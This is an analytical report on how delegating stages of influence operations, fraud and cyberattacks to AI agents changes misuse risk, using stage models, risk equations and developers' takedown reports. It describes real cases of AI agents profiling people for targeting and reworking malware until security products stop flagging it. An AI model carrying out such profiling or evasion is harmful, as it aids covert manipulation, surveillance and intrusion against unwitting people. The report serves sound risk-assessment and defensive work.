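# Which Decisions, Once Handed to an AI Agent, Most Raise the Risk of Misuse

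## The stages of a misuse operation and what it means to delegate one

People who misuse AI models for covert propaganda, fraud, surveillance or hacking work in stages. They choose targets, make something to send, deliver it, avoid detection, and change course when a plan fails. Until recently, people made all the decisions in these stages, even when software did much of the work. AI developers now regularly publish cases in which a model did most of the work, and a few in which it also made some of the decisions. If a model takes over one part of an operation and people keep the rest, which part should worry us most?

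The public record on this question is fullest for influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses nearly the same definition. Fraudsters, surveillance contractors and hackers have other goals but go through many of the same steps.

### One campaign in five stages

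In an invented example, the town of Tarnbridge will vote in spring on whether to replace its old tram with buses. A bus manufacturer that wants the contract quietly hires a consultant to make it look as though ordinary residents want buses.

The consultant begins with target selection. He decides that he can't win over the tram's regular passengers and chooses two other groups: cyclists, who dislike the rails, and people in the eastern suburbs, where the tram does not go. The next stage is content generation. He writes comments and a letter to the local paper, which he signs as a retired tram driver who has changed his mind. The driver is a persona, an invented or borrowed identity that an operator speaks through. During distribution, he tries to get the letter into the paper, into the neighbourhood groups and in front of people who will pass it on. Evasion means keeping moderators, reporters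 and residents from noticing that he is both the retired driver and a worried suburban mother. The cyclists are indifferent, a remark about the school run catches on among parents, and one forum suspends two of his accounts. He responds with adaptation, which returns him to target selection: he drops the cyclists, turns to parents and moves to another forum.

Suppose the consultant writes well but nobody in Tarnbridge reads his letters. Distribution is then his bottleneck, the stage that limits what the whole operation achieves. A model that drafted a thousand more letters would change almost nothing, while one that got a single letter into the right group might change a good deal. A stage's contribution is therefore roughly the harm added when the model takes over that stage and the actor carries out the others as before.

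### Where stage models come from

Defenders developed this way of dividing an operation into stages. Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the sequence of steps an attacker has to complete before hitting a target. The idea is attractive because breaking any one step can stop the attack. In 2011 the computer security researchers Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin applied it to network intrusions. *Understanding Influence Operations in Social Media* describes their work as a fusion of internet attacks with traditional military concepts. Their chain had seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives.

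Stage models of propaganda came later. *Toward an Information Operations Kill Chain* (Schneier, 2019) proposed one for information attacks on democracies. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published RICHDATA, a model of disinformation campaigns described in its report *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns*. In this model, operators study an audience, build infrastructure such as accounts and believable personas, produce content, deploy it, amplify it, engage real users through trolling, and "actualise" the campaign by changing minds or moving people to act.

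In *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) propose a single chain for hacking, scams, harassment and influence operations, arguing that real operations mix them. Their Online Operations Kill Chain has ten links: acquiring assets, disguising them, gathering information, coordinating and planning, testing platform defences, evading detection, indiscriminate engagement, targeted engagement, compromising assets, and enabling longevity. It is longer than earlier chains mostly because they start with reconnaissance, and an operator needs an account, and probably an email address and a disguise, before looking around a social network. The links are modular, so an operation can skip some. Nimmo and Hutchins built the chain for operations in which both source and target are human, and it fits attacks by one machine on another less well, which matters when cyber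 operations serve as a comparison.

DISARM is the most detailed framework. According to the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Framework*, volunteers began work on it in 2017 and launched it in 2019 under the name AMITT, and the European Union, the United Nations and NATO have since used it. Debunk.org's *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)* describes the current version, which has four phases (plan, prepare, execute, assess), 16 tactics and 391 techniques. Each technique has a code, so analysts can count the same behaviour across cases. The code records that a technique was present, but not who used it, how many people saw the result or whether it did any harm.

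The five stages are much broader than those in the longer models. Target selection covers what those models call reconnaissance, audience analysis and microtargeting. Distribution covers deployment, amplification and trolling. It also combines posting blindly with placing content before a chosen audience, which Nimmo and Hutchins treat separately. Evasion covers disguise, testing defences and dodging them. Adaptation combines learning from results with surviving a takedown, though an operator can be good at the second and bad at the first. Content generation, by contrast, has no link of its own in the Online Operations Kill Chain, possibly because that model includes only behaviour that investigators can observe, and until recently few of them could observe content being written.

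The five stages leave out planning, infrastructure and the effect on the audience. The DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Blue framework* lists "plan strategy" and "plan objectives" as separate tactics, and in the Tarnbridge case the manufacturer had done that planning before the consultant started. Infrastructure means the accounts, domains, phone numbers and payments needed to get anything online. Omitting it is convenient, but it hides a bottleneck for any operator short of credible accounts. The effect on the audience is left out deliberately, because it is the outcome of an operation and can't be delegated. An earlier forecast by OpenAI and its research partners divided the problem differently, into building a model, getting access to it, disseminating its output and forming beliefs. That division is useful for finding places to intervene, but less useful for deciding which of the operator's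 own choices to worry about.

### Tasks, decisions and the ladder of autonomy

Every stage of a misuse operation includes both tasks and decisions that a person can delegate to a model. A delegated task is work the model carries out after a person has decided what to do, while a delegated decision is a choice the model makes itself. If the consultant "used AI for distribution," he may have chosen the group and the hour and had a model send the material, which delegates only a task. Or he may have told the model to find readers and left the rest to it, which also delegates decisions.

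| Stage | Delegated task | Delegated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Sort a list of Tarnbridge groups by neighbourhood | Choose which groups to approach and which to leave alone |
| Content generation | Write up the consultant's argument in the voice of the retired driver | Choose the argument and invent someone to make it |
| Distribution | Post the letter where and when the consultant said | Choose the place, the hour and whom to answer |
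| Evasion | Reword a text that sounds too much like the last one | Judge that moderators have become suspicious, and go quiet |
| Adaptation | Tabulate which letters drew replies | Drop the cyclists and turn to parents |

The line between carrying out a task and making a decision is blurry, especially in content generation, where writing any letter means choosing several hundred words. A workable test is to count a choice as a decision if a different one would have changed whom the operation affected or what it did next. Choosing a synonym is then part of the task, while the switch from targeting cyclists to targeting parents is a decision.

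How much a model is left to decide can be described in four levels. At the first, the model advises. The consultant asks which districts use the tram least and does everything else himself. At the second, it executes what he has specified. At the third, it decides under review, proposing groups and a timetable for him to approve. At the fourth, it decides alone, and he learns what it decided only if he checks afterwards. Models at the higher levels are normally agents, AI models that take actions through tools over many steps towards a goal. Review is the least stable of the four levels. Someone who approves four posts a day probably reads them, but someone who approves four hundred mostly clicks without reading, so the model is in practice deciding alone even though review is still formally in place.

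Real operations span the full range of delegation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) collects cases that the company, which develops the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In some, hackers used Claude as a conversational engineering assistant. In others, they had it run commands on victims' networks while a person made each targeting decision. In others still, groups of agents worked against several victims in parallel for hours or days. Even in the most autonomous of these cyber cases, people stayed heavily involved in choosing targets, making money from the findings and reviewing results.

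An AI can also run unattended without making the main decisions. One man in Bangladesh wrote a script that called Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three fabricated news stories and 15 image prompts, and a second script queued the finished videos for upload far in advance. The operation ran with little supervision, but he had chosen the party to promote, the opponents to smear, the audience and the format before the script ran, which puts Claude on the second rung. A Russian espionage group's agents had less effect on an audience but made more of the decisions. They watched for security products that flagged the group's malware, then reworked it until those products stopped flagging it.

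Anthropic's investigators warn against assuming that danger rises with each rung. They treat autonomy and harm as separate axes, and note that a human directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions they found. Autonomy made operations cheaper, faster and larger, but the harm also depended on other things, such as the choice of victim.

### Measuring how far an operation got

Investigators who compare influence operations mostly use the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (2020) and revised in an essay for Smith, Bateman and Jackson's *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (2022). The scale rates an operation by how many platforms its content is on and how many communities the content has reached. Platforms include newspapers, broadcasters and celebrities' statements as well as social media. A community is a group of like-minded people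 who get their news from a common source.

In Category One, content stays in one community on one platform. Examples are Twitter bots that retweet only each other and a partisan page whose thousands of followers all agreed with it already. Category Two covers content that either appears on several platforms but stays in one community on each, or reaches several communities on a single platform. Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation, was in this category for most of its existence. It planted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, where real users typically ignored them. Category Three content reaches several communities on several platforms, which Nimmo regards as a tipping point because journalists may be about to notice it.

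From Category Four on, the content has spread beyond social media. In Category Four, mainstream outlets report it uncritically, as the *Los Angeles Times* did in 2017 when it embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts in an article about Starbucks hiring refugees. In Category Five, a celebrity or politician amplifies it. Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, moved the operation Secondary Infektion straight from Category Two to Five when, shortly before a general election, he unveiled trade documents it had planted online. Category Six means a direct effect on events, law, policy or diplomacy, or a credible risk of one. For example, Pakistan's government summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event run by an operation called Indian Chronicles. The 2020 version also put any call for violence in Category Six, but the 2022 essay excludes generic threats from people with no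 evident means of carrying them out.

Nimmo calls all this "potential impact" because people have to see the content to be swayed by it, but may see it and not care. Long campaigns also need more than one rating. Spamouflage, a persistent pro-Chinese network, stayed at Category Two until Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted one of its videos to 1.7 million followers, which raised it to Category Five.

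Developers have adopted the scale, and their more recent ratings are higher. None of the five operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) scored above Category Two. Of the nine influence cases Anthropic published in 2026, eight have a rating: one at Category One, three at Two, three at Three and one at Four. The difference may not reflect a real increase, because each company chose and rated its own cases and the definitions leave room for interpretation. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, though it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond those accounts. Under Nimmo's definitions, the operation seems to belong in Category Two unless each channel counts as a separate community.

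A deeper problem with the scale is that some operations don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the scale suits campaigns that try to go viral but misses those that work through individual conversations or by becoming part of a community. A persona that won the confidence of three parliamentary aides could do real damage and still rate as Category One. The scale is also not useful for fraud or hacking, which are better measured by money lost and records stolen.

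### Takedown reports as evidence

Most public knowledge of what criminals and propagandists delegate comes from takedown reports, in which companies describe misuse operations they found and removed. A case usually starts with an automated detection or a tip. OpenAI alerted Anthropic to an operator in Kenya who had been active on OpenAI's platform, and researchers who track the Wagner mercenary company alerted Anthropic to one in the Central African Republic. Investigators then review the accounts' activity, look for matching public posts, exchange findings with outside researchers, ban the accounts and use what they learned to build new detectors.

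An AI developer may therefore see someone planning a campaign and choosing its targets, whereas a social media company generally finds an operation when its posts are already circulating. But Anthropic says its visibility into an operation "ends once it's live", and developers see only part of the preparation. The operator in the Central African Republic seems to have done most of his planning before he typed anything to Claude, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes operators who use different companies' models at different points in their work. Nimmo and Hutchins had already observed that no single team of defenders sees everything, which was one of their reasons for wanting a shared vocabulary.

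Counts of published cases are hard to use for comparing stages because they partly reflect what developers can see. Content generation leaves a full transcript on the developer's servers, while distribution and adaptation largely happen elsewhere.

The choice of cases adds a second distortion. Anthropic states that its examples are not typical misuse and that it picked the most notable and novel ones, so it is more likely to report an unattended team of agents than another batch of fake comments. Undetected operations, which are presumably the more careful ones, are missing. So are most operations that run on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and use outside the developer's control. OpenAI and its partners forecast that propagandists would drift towards such models if companies restricted the others. A takedown report is therefore good evidence that somebody has delegated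 a certain decision at least once, but poor evidence of how often this happens. It also supports at best an informed guess about uplift, the harm an actor can do with the model minus what the same actor could do without it, because nobody observed the actor working without the model.

Much of the detail comes from the operators' own paperwork. The people behind the accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) had ChatGPT draft and polish their work reports. An individual linked to Chinese law enforcement asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Such documents reveal methods but are much less reliable about results, since people write them for bosses and clients. For example, a Turkish firm that sold election manipulation in Malaysia advertised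 its system as "military-grade", and its dashboards showed engagement in the millions that Anthropic could not verify.

The best-documented case of this inflation predates the current agents. Doppelganger was a Russian campaign that cloned the websites of well-known European newspapers, and one of its contractors was a Moscow firm called the Social Design Agency. Pamment and Tsurtsumia examined more than 3,000 of the firm's leaked documents in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, a 2025 study published by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. They concluded that some Western analyses had overestimated the campaign's impact, and that the firm had used the countermeasures against it to strengthen its own position.

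## Calculating how much one delegated stage adds to the risk

Nobody sees the same campaign run both with and without a model, so researchers estimate uplift by breaking the risk into parts, estimating each part with and without AI, and combining the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers did something similar for nuclear reactors in the 1970s. They split a complex failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and calculated the probability of the whole. The same approach can estimate how much a single delegated stage adds to the risk, though the estimate depends heavily on which other stages people still carry out.

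### Risk as a product of four factors

SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, uses an equation with four factors, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*:

risk = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 100 gangs each try a certain fraud 50 times a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs a victim $10,000. The expected loss is $1 million a year. That loss doubles if a model lets every gang make twice as many attempts, or if it raises the success rate to 4%.

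For an influence operation, the last two factors are harder to estimate. Success might mean that the content spreads beyond the communities where the operator planted it, and the harm that follows has no agreed unit. The equation is still useful for comparisons, such as whether delegating a stage makes the risk twice or ten times as large.

The five stages act on different factors. In the Tarnbridge campaign, the main effects would be roughly these:

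| Stage | Factors it mainly moves | How |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Chance of success, harm per success | The consultant approaches parents, who can be swayed, instead of cyclists |
| Content generation | Attempts per actor | He sends more letters in the same week |
| Distribution | Chance of success | A letter reaches a group whose members pass it on |
| Evasion | Attempts per actor | His accounts survive long enough to post again |
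| Adaptation | Chance of success on later attempts | He builds on the remark about the school run |

Delegating a stage can also increase the number of actors, if that stage was what kept some people out. For example, a foreign firm that has money and accounts but nobody who writes natural English could not take part without a model to do the writing.

In terms of the equation, a stage's contribution is the risk when the model runs only that stage, minus the risk when people run all five, with the operator's budget and working hours unchanged. Dividing the first risk by the second gives the contribution as a multiple, which is often more convenient. Each stage has two contributions, one from delegating its tasks and one from delegating its decisions as well. For example, a model that posts the consultant's letter where he tells it to may save him an afternoon, while a model that finds a better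 group than he would have found raises his chance of success.

### The labour formula

Saved time is the easiest effect to calculate. If *s* is the share of the work that the operator delegates, and *k* is how many times faster the model does it, then:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

The part that people keep, 1 − s, takes as long as before, while the delegated part shrinks to s/k. This is Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and originally described computers with many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI-assisted work, with agents in place of processors. The speed-up cannot exceed 1 / (1 − s), however many agents someone adds.

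The following numbers are invented for illustration. An operation takes 100 hours of work a week: 50 for content generation, 20 for distribution and 10 for each of the other three stages. A model does any of this work 20 times faster than a person. The operator delegates one stage after another.

| Delegated stages | Hours the same work now takes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1× |
| Content generation | 52.5 | 1.9× |
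| Content generation and distribution | 33.5 | 3.0× |
| The same, plus target selection | 24 | 4.2× |
| All but adaptation | 14.5 | 6.9× |
| All five | 5 | 20× |

Adaptation takes a person ten hours, but the speed-up from delegating it depends on when the operator does so. Delegating it first makes the operation only 1.1 times as fast, while delegating it last nearly triples the speed-up, from 6.9× to 20×, because those ten hours are most of the 14.5 that remain. The order matters for other stages too. Delegating content generation would multiply the speed more than tenfold if it were the last human stage.

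Even if the model wrote instantly, delegating content generation alone would at most double the speed, and delegating everything except adaptation would increase it at most tenfold.

So there is no single answer to how much one stage adds. One compromise is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a stage's contribution over every order in which the stages could be delegated (120 orders for five stages). On a logarithmic scale, content generation accounts for 41% of the total gain in the example, distribution for 21%, and each of the other three stages for just under 13%. Content generation takes half the hours but accounts for less than half the gain because the smaller stages add so much when they are delegated last.

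For a developer assessing a new model, that average is less useful than knowing what operators have already delegated. If most of them already use a model to generate content, a model that generates it even faster adds almost nothing. A model that takes over distribution makes the operation 1.6 times as fast for an operator who has already delegated content generation, but 1.2 times as fast for one who has delegated nothing.

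*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which uses the formula for hardware design, points out that real work does not run strictly one step after another, so the time it takes also depends on which tasks are waiting for others and on when people are available. This matters particularly for decisions. The consultant may need only five minutes to decide to leave a forum that has suspended his accounts, but if he is asleep when they are suspended, the operation may stand still for eight hours. A calculation based on working hours counts only the five minutes, so it understates what he would gain by delegating the decision.

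Agents also lose time coordinating with each other, which reduces the gain. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds a term to Amdahl's law for this. If coordination halved the model's speed in the example, delegating content generation alone would still give 1.8×, but delegating all five stages would give 10× instead of 20×. The five-stage gain would also fall to 10× if the operator spent five hours a week checking the model's decisions.

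Some stages are also harder to speed up. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found in experiments that extra agents helped most with tasks that split into independent parts and hardly at all when each step depended on the one before. Writing a thousand comments splits easily, but adaptation is closer to a chain of dependent steps because an operator can't learn from replies before they arrive. A *k* of 20 is therefore probably far too high for adaptation.

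### When a faster operation does no more harm

Saving time affects risk mainly by increasing the number of attempts, and extra attempts add little to it if they reach the same people. Suppose the consultant sends 20 times as many letters but still has access to only three neighbourhood groups, whose members now see his argument 20 times. If the extra letters persuade nobody new, the chance of success per letter falls to a twentieth and the risk stays the same.

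A higher volume can also use up resources that the model doesn't supply, such as accounts. If each post has a 1% chance of getting its account suspended, an account lasts about 100 posts on average, however quickly the consultant makes them. To post 20 times as fast, he needs 20 times as many accounts.

Speed is more dangerous when each attempt can reach somebody new. A fraudster who messages 20 times as many new people may well find close to 20 times as many who pay. A propagandist could get a similar effect by spending the saved hours on a second town instead of on more letters to Tarnbridge. *The Novelty Bottleneck* makes the general point, known as Gustafson's law, that people often use extra capacity to take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner.

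The best available estimates for cyberattacks also suggest that volume is rarely the main problem. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the four-factor equation to nine kinds of attack, and attempts per actor was never the factor that changed most. The paper's explanation is that more attacks would draw more police attention and that attackers would run short of infrastructure. This finding exposes a weakness in any safety threshold based on time saved, such as the doubling of productivity on cyber tasks that OpenAI once proposed, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

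### What the stages cost an operator

To apply the labour formula to a real operation, researchers need to know how the work divides between stages. The evidence is thin because propagandists don't publish their financial records. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) used job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll farms. These sources suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, for an average labour cost of about 44 cents per post.

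In Musser's main scenario, a model drafts posts and a person approves or rejects them. Whether this saves money depends on how quickly the person can check drafts and what share of them are usable. Someone who can check four drafts in the time it takes to write one post breaks even when one draft in four is usable. Musser's average break-even point was also 25%, with a plausible range of 12% to 51%. A highly reliable model would cut the cost of content by up to 70%. At 75% usable drafts, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million.

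Musser's comparison with full automation is still useful, although these figures are now mainly of historical interest because models have become much cheaper and more reliable. When a person approved every post, a highly reliable model cut the cost of a post from 44 cents to about 13, and wages were still the main expense. Without that person, a post cost about one cent. Delegating the writing therefore saved more per post, about 31 cents compared with 12, but also delegating the decision to publish removed more than nine-tenths of the remaining cost.

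Musser stressed that content is only one part of an operation, and that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more. If accounts took up most of a propagandist's budget, even free content would cut the total cost by less than half. Musser also doubted that cheap text would let operations grow without limit, since large networks are hard to hide from the platforms.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) looks at whole cyberattacks and argues that the main danger is a sharp drop in the time, money or skill needed for stages that used to demand a lot of it. To find those stages, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The experts estimated how many working days and how much money each phase would take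 if a typical Google security specialist repeated the attack without AI. Each expert made estimates for two attacks, and a second expert either estimated the same attack or commented on the first estimate.

Rodriguez and colleagues counted a phase as a bottleneck if it needed at least 10% of the total resources. This definition is narrower than "the stage that limits what an operation achieves", since a phase can use many resources without often failing. Weaponisation, which means preparing the malicious code, was the most common bottleneck, occurring in nine of the 13 attacks and taking 36% of resources on average. Reconnaissance, the nearest equivalent to target selection, was a bottleneck in seven attacks and averaged 19%. Installation was a bottleneck in only two attacks and averaged 3%. In large data breaches, resource use was spread more evenly across phases.

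Given those shares, the labour formula implies that the budget for one average attack would pay for about 1.6 attacks if AI made weaponisation free, and about 2.2 if it made reconnaissance free too. These gains are modest, but the experts were estimating costs for someone who already knows how to do the work. A gang with nobody who can write the malicious code can't attack because it can't complete that phase. Delegating the phase to a model raises the number of actors able to attack, and we can't estimate how many there would be from a Google specialist's costs.

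Rodriguez and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges, but that score is far too old to use for current models. Their criticism of the tests available at the time is more useful. They said most tests measured how well a model could exploit software flaws, while few covered reconnaissance, evasion or staying inside a network unnoticed.

### How likely each step is to succeed

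In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues put more weight on probabilities than on costs because a cheap step can still be the one that usually fails. They also suggest that probabilities may work better across different kinds of risk.

SaferAI applied its six-step method to cyberattacks. First, the researchers chose nine scenarios, from amateurs sending phishing emails to a state stealing weapons designs. Second, they divided each scenario into the four factors, and divided the chance of success further using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker objectives such as getting into a network and spreading through it. Third, they used past cases and security reports to estimate every factor for a world without useful AI. Fourth, they chose two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, to indicate what a model can do. Fifth, they asked experts how each factor would change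 if attackers had a model that could solve a given test problem. Finally, they drew thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to calculate a spread of possible losses.

Human experts completed the fifth step for only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. The researchers invited 43 specialists, and the nine who accepted gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers prompted with descriptions of five invented experts.

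With the best models of October 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose further in a second calculation, which assumed a model that could solve all the test problems. This second calculation is probably the better guide to current models. No single factor accounted for most of the increase. AI raised the chance of success most for getting into the network, running malicious code and doing the final damage, such as encrypting files. A more detailed breakdown in the same study adds two steps, gaining higher access rights and moving through the network.

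AI helped least with the steps that depended on the victim. In the ransomware scenario, Claude's estimates of the chance that a company would pay and of the size of the ransom barely changed. Both depended on the company's finances, backups, insurance and policies, which a more skilful attacker could do little about. The human experts disagreed more about payment than about most other steps. Some thought a model could find more damaging data to threaten the company with, or write more persuasive demands.

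In the estimates for this scenario without AI, the last step limits the overall chance of success the most. The chance of success was about 60% for getting in, 50% for running the code, 70% for gaining higher access rights, 65% for moving through the network, 80% for doing the damage and 30% for getting paid, which multiply to about 3%. If a model made the first five steps certain, the overall chance would rise only to 30%. Making payment certain would more than triple the original 3%, a bigger gain than from perfecting any other single step, but payment is the step that attackers control least. Influence operations similarly depend at the end on whether readers believe what they see and pass it on.

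### Independent stages and expert guesses

Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is safe only if each one is conditional on the stages before it. Jackson and colleagues note that some simpler risk models treat their variables as independent or only weakly related, and so leave out how later stages of an attack depend on earlier ones. Murray and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking for the probability of each step assuming the previous one had succeeded.

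But a step in their calculation can only succeed or fail, while in practice the quality of early work affects everything that follows. Good reconnaissance leads the attacker to a victim who is easier to deceive and more likely to pay. In several scenarios, the researchers set reconnaissance's chance of success at 100% and accounted for its quality in the chances of the later steps. They sometimes did the same for evading defences. This is reasonable for calculating the total risk, but it attributes part of what target selection and evasion contribute to other steps.

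The results cover adaptation even less. None of the 14 objectives in the catalogue is about changing a plan that isn't working, and the researchers leave help with strategy and planning for future work. The study is therefore a better guide to delegated tasks than to delegated decisions.

It also can't show the effect of order seen in the labour example. Murray and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the increase in risk among the four factors. Because the factors are multiplied together, each one gets the same credit on a logarithmic scale whether it comes first or last. Any interaction between them has to be in the experts' estimates already.

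In influence operations, such interactions are likely to be strong, and they can raise or lower the risk. Musser observed that investigators often catch propagandists because many accounts post the same text. A model that words every post differently therefore helps with evasion even if the operator delegates only the writing. But an operator who uses the same model to post far more often may become easier to spot. Adding five separate contributions could therefore give a total that is much too low or much too high.

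The expert estimates also contain errors, which multiplication makes worse. If someone overestimates each of six steps by 20%, the result is about three times too high. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts whose estimates were further from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts and averaged only 0.38. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value.

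The experts agreed much more on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers or the cost of the damage. Claude also differed from them most on quantities, some of which it put up to 70% lower, while its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average. The experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times Claude's. Claude's estimates also explain the odd fall in risk in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but part of the fall occurred because it tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off the most costly outcomes.

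Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers and find comparisons between scenarios and steps more useful. Numbers for other kinds of misuse would be even less reliable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes multiplying the uplift at each stage for biological weapons too, but notes that experts in that field have to reason about attacks that have never happened. Influence operations are somewhere in between, because hundreds of cases are known but researchers have measured the effect of very few. For cyberattacks, tests on simulated networks can replace some of the guesses with measured success rates, but they can't show how many people would attempt an attack or how many victims would pay.

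## Choosing targets

Target selection involves three decisions: which audience to address, which individuals to approach, and whom to harm. The Tarnbridge consultant chooses an audience when he drops the cyclists and turns to parents. He would be choosing an individual if he looked for the mother whose opinion the other parents follow and wrote to her privately. He would be choosing whom to harm if he collected embarrassing stories about the councillor who defends the tram. A bad choice of victim can hurt someone who has no part in the tram dispute, whereas he would only lose an afternoon by choosing the wrong audience.

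### From data to a decision

The process is similar whether the operator wants to persuade people, defraud them or arrest them. It starts with collecting data, such as social media posts, voter rolls, search results or stolen databases. A model condenses the data on each person into a profile. It then ranks the profiles by what the operator cares about, such as how rich, lonely, persuadable or hostile to the government someone seems. Finally, a person or the model sets a cutoff and acts on the names above it.

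Anthropic describes several operations that used Claude for the middle steps. One account, which investigators connected to the commercial intelligence vendor S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, gave Claude social media posts in batches of about 25. Claude returned each poster's likely location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating for each finding. An operator aligned with the Chinese government used conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups to find people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Claude profiled people for money trouble, separation from their families and disillusionment, and scored how approachable they seemed.

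Errors can enter at every step. People who post little hardly appear in the data, and two people with the same name can end up in one profile. The profile also includes guesses. The review *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) cites research in which models inferred political preferences from a single tweet, but a method that does well on average can still be wrong about a particular person. A ranking may also measure the wrong thing, such as how loudly people criticise the government rather than whether they organise anything. And a busy analyst may mistake the confidence rating that a model writes next to its answer for a measured error rate.

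Ranking is also the delegated task that most easily becomes a delegated decision. Suppose a model ranks 10,000 people and an analyst picks 40 from the top 100. The analyst has formally made the choice, but the model has already ruled out the other 9,900 people, whom the analyst never saw.

### Addressing an audience

The Turkish firm's election platform for Malaysia had the most elaborate audience targeting of Anthropic's cases. Its operators used Claude to build a system that combined census and electoral data, including millions of voter records, to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The targeting focused on race, religion and royalty, the country's most sensitive subjects. The platform had about a thousand fake X accounts and an invented news site, Malaysia Pulse, to reach these voters.

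Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because its content appeared on several platforms but showed no sign of spreading into real communities. Detailed knowledge of 222 electorates apparently did not help the content reach real people. Customers could also set how many artificial views a target should receive, which hardly required that knowledge, and Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the prime minister's account. The low rating is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the platform may not have had time to build an audience. The operators registered the news site's domain only in May 2026, and Anthropic's reporting period ended in August.

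It is also unclear how much of the targeting Claude decided. The customers chose the country, the constituencies came from the electoral map, and Claude mainly did the engineering. A Malaysian campaign manager would already know the marginal seats and the sensitive issues, but a firm in Istanbul might not. Having an agent choose audiences therefore probably helps most when the user is a foreigner who would otherwise have to hire somebody local.

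The best-known claims about AI targeting concern GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded in 2010 by a research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences (Defense One, 2025). Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained internal documents from the firm, and the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) announced the release of nearly 400 pages that September. In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson and Goldstein (2026), who worked on the leak, describe a system that collects social media data, builds profiles of individuals, then engages them through AI personas that adapt to each person. The files include profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and over 2,000 American political figures and thought leaders (Axios, *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*).

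Much less is known about whether the system works. GoLaxy claimed in the documents to have worked for Chinese intelligence and military institutions, but Defense One notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control. The researchers believe that the firm ran campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and at Taiwan's 2024 election. GoLaxy denies the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents, which were not yet public when it reported on them. None of these accounts includes a measurement of how accurate the profiles were, or evidence that a persona changed anyone's mind. A profile of a senator doesn't show that GoLaxy ever contacted the senator. Most of the information needed for such a profile is public, and a company selling a product has good reason to compile a long list. The documents are therefore poor evidence of uplift, although they are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted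 to automate.

### Tailoring political messages

Profiles are supposed to make propaganda more persuasive by letting the operator give each reader the argument most likely to work on them, which campaigners call microtargeting. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested this on 8,587 people in the United States. Participants supplied ten facts about themselves, such as age, occupation and party. Most then read a message of about 200 words that GPT-4 wrote on the spot using one to nine of those facts. Others read a message that GPT-4 wrote without any facts about them, or one that it tailored to false information. Each message argued for a position on one of four issues. A control group read nothing.

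Tailored messages raised support by 4.83 percentage points on average and untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be chance. On two of the issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO, the untailored message was clearly better. Each additional fact given to GPT-4 changed the effect by a statistically insignificant 0.13 points. Messages based on false information raised support by only 3.12 points, about half the effect of untailored ones, so an operator with bad profiles may be worse off than one with none.

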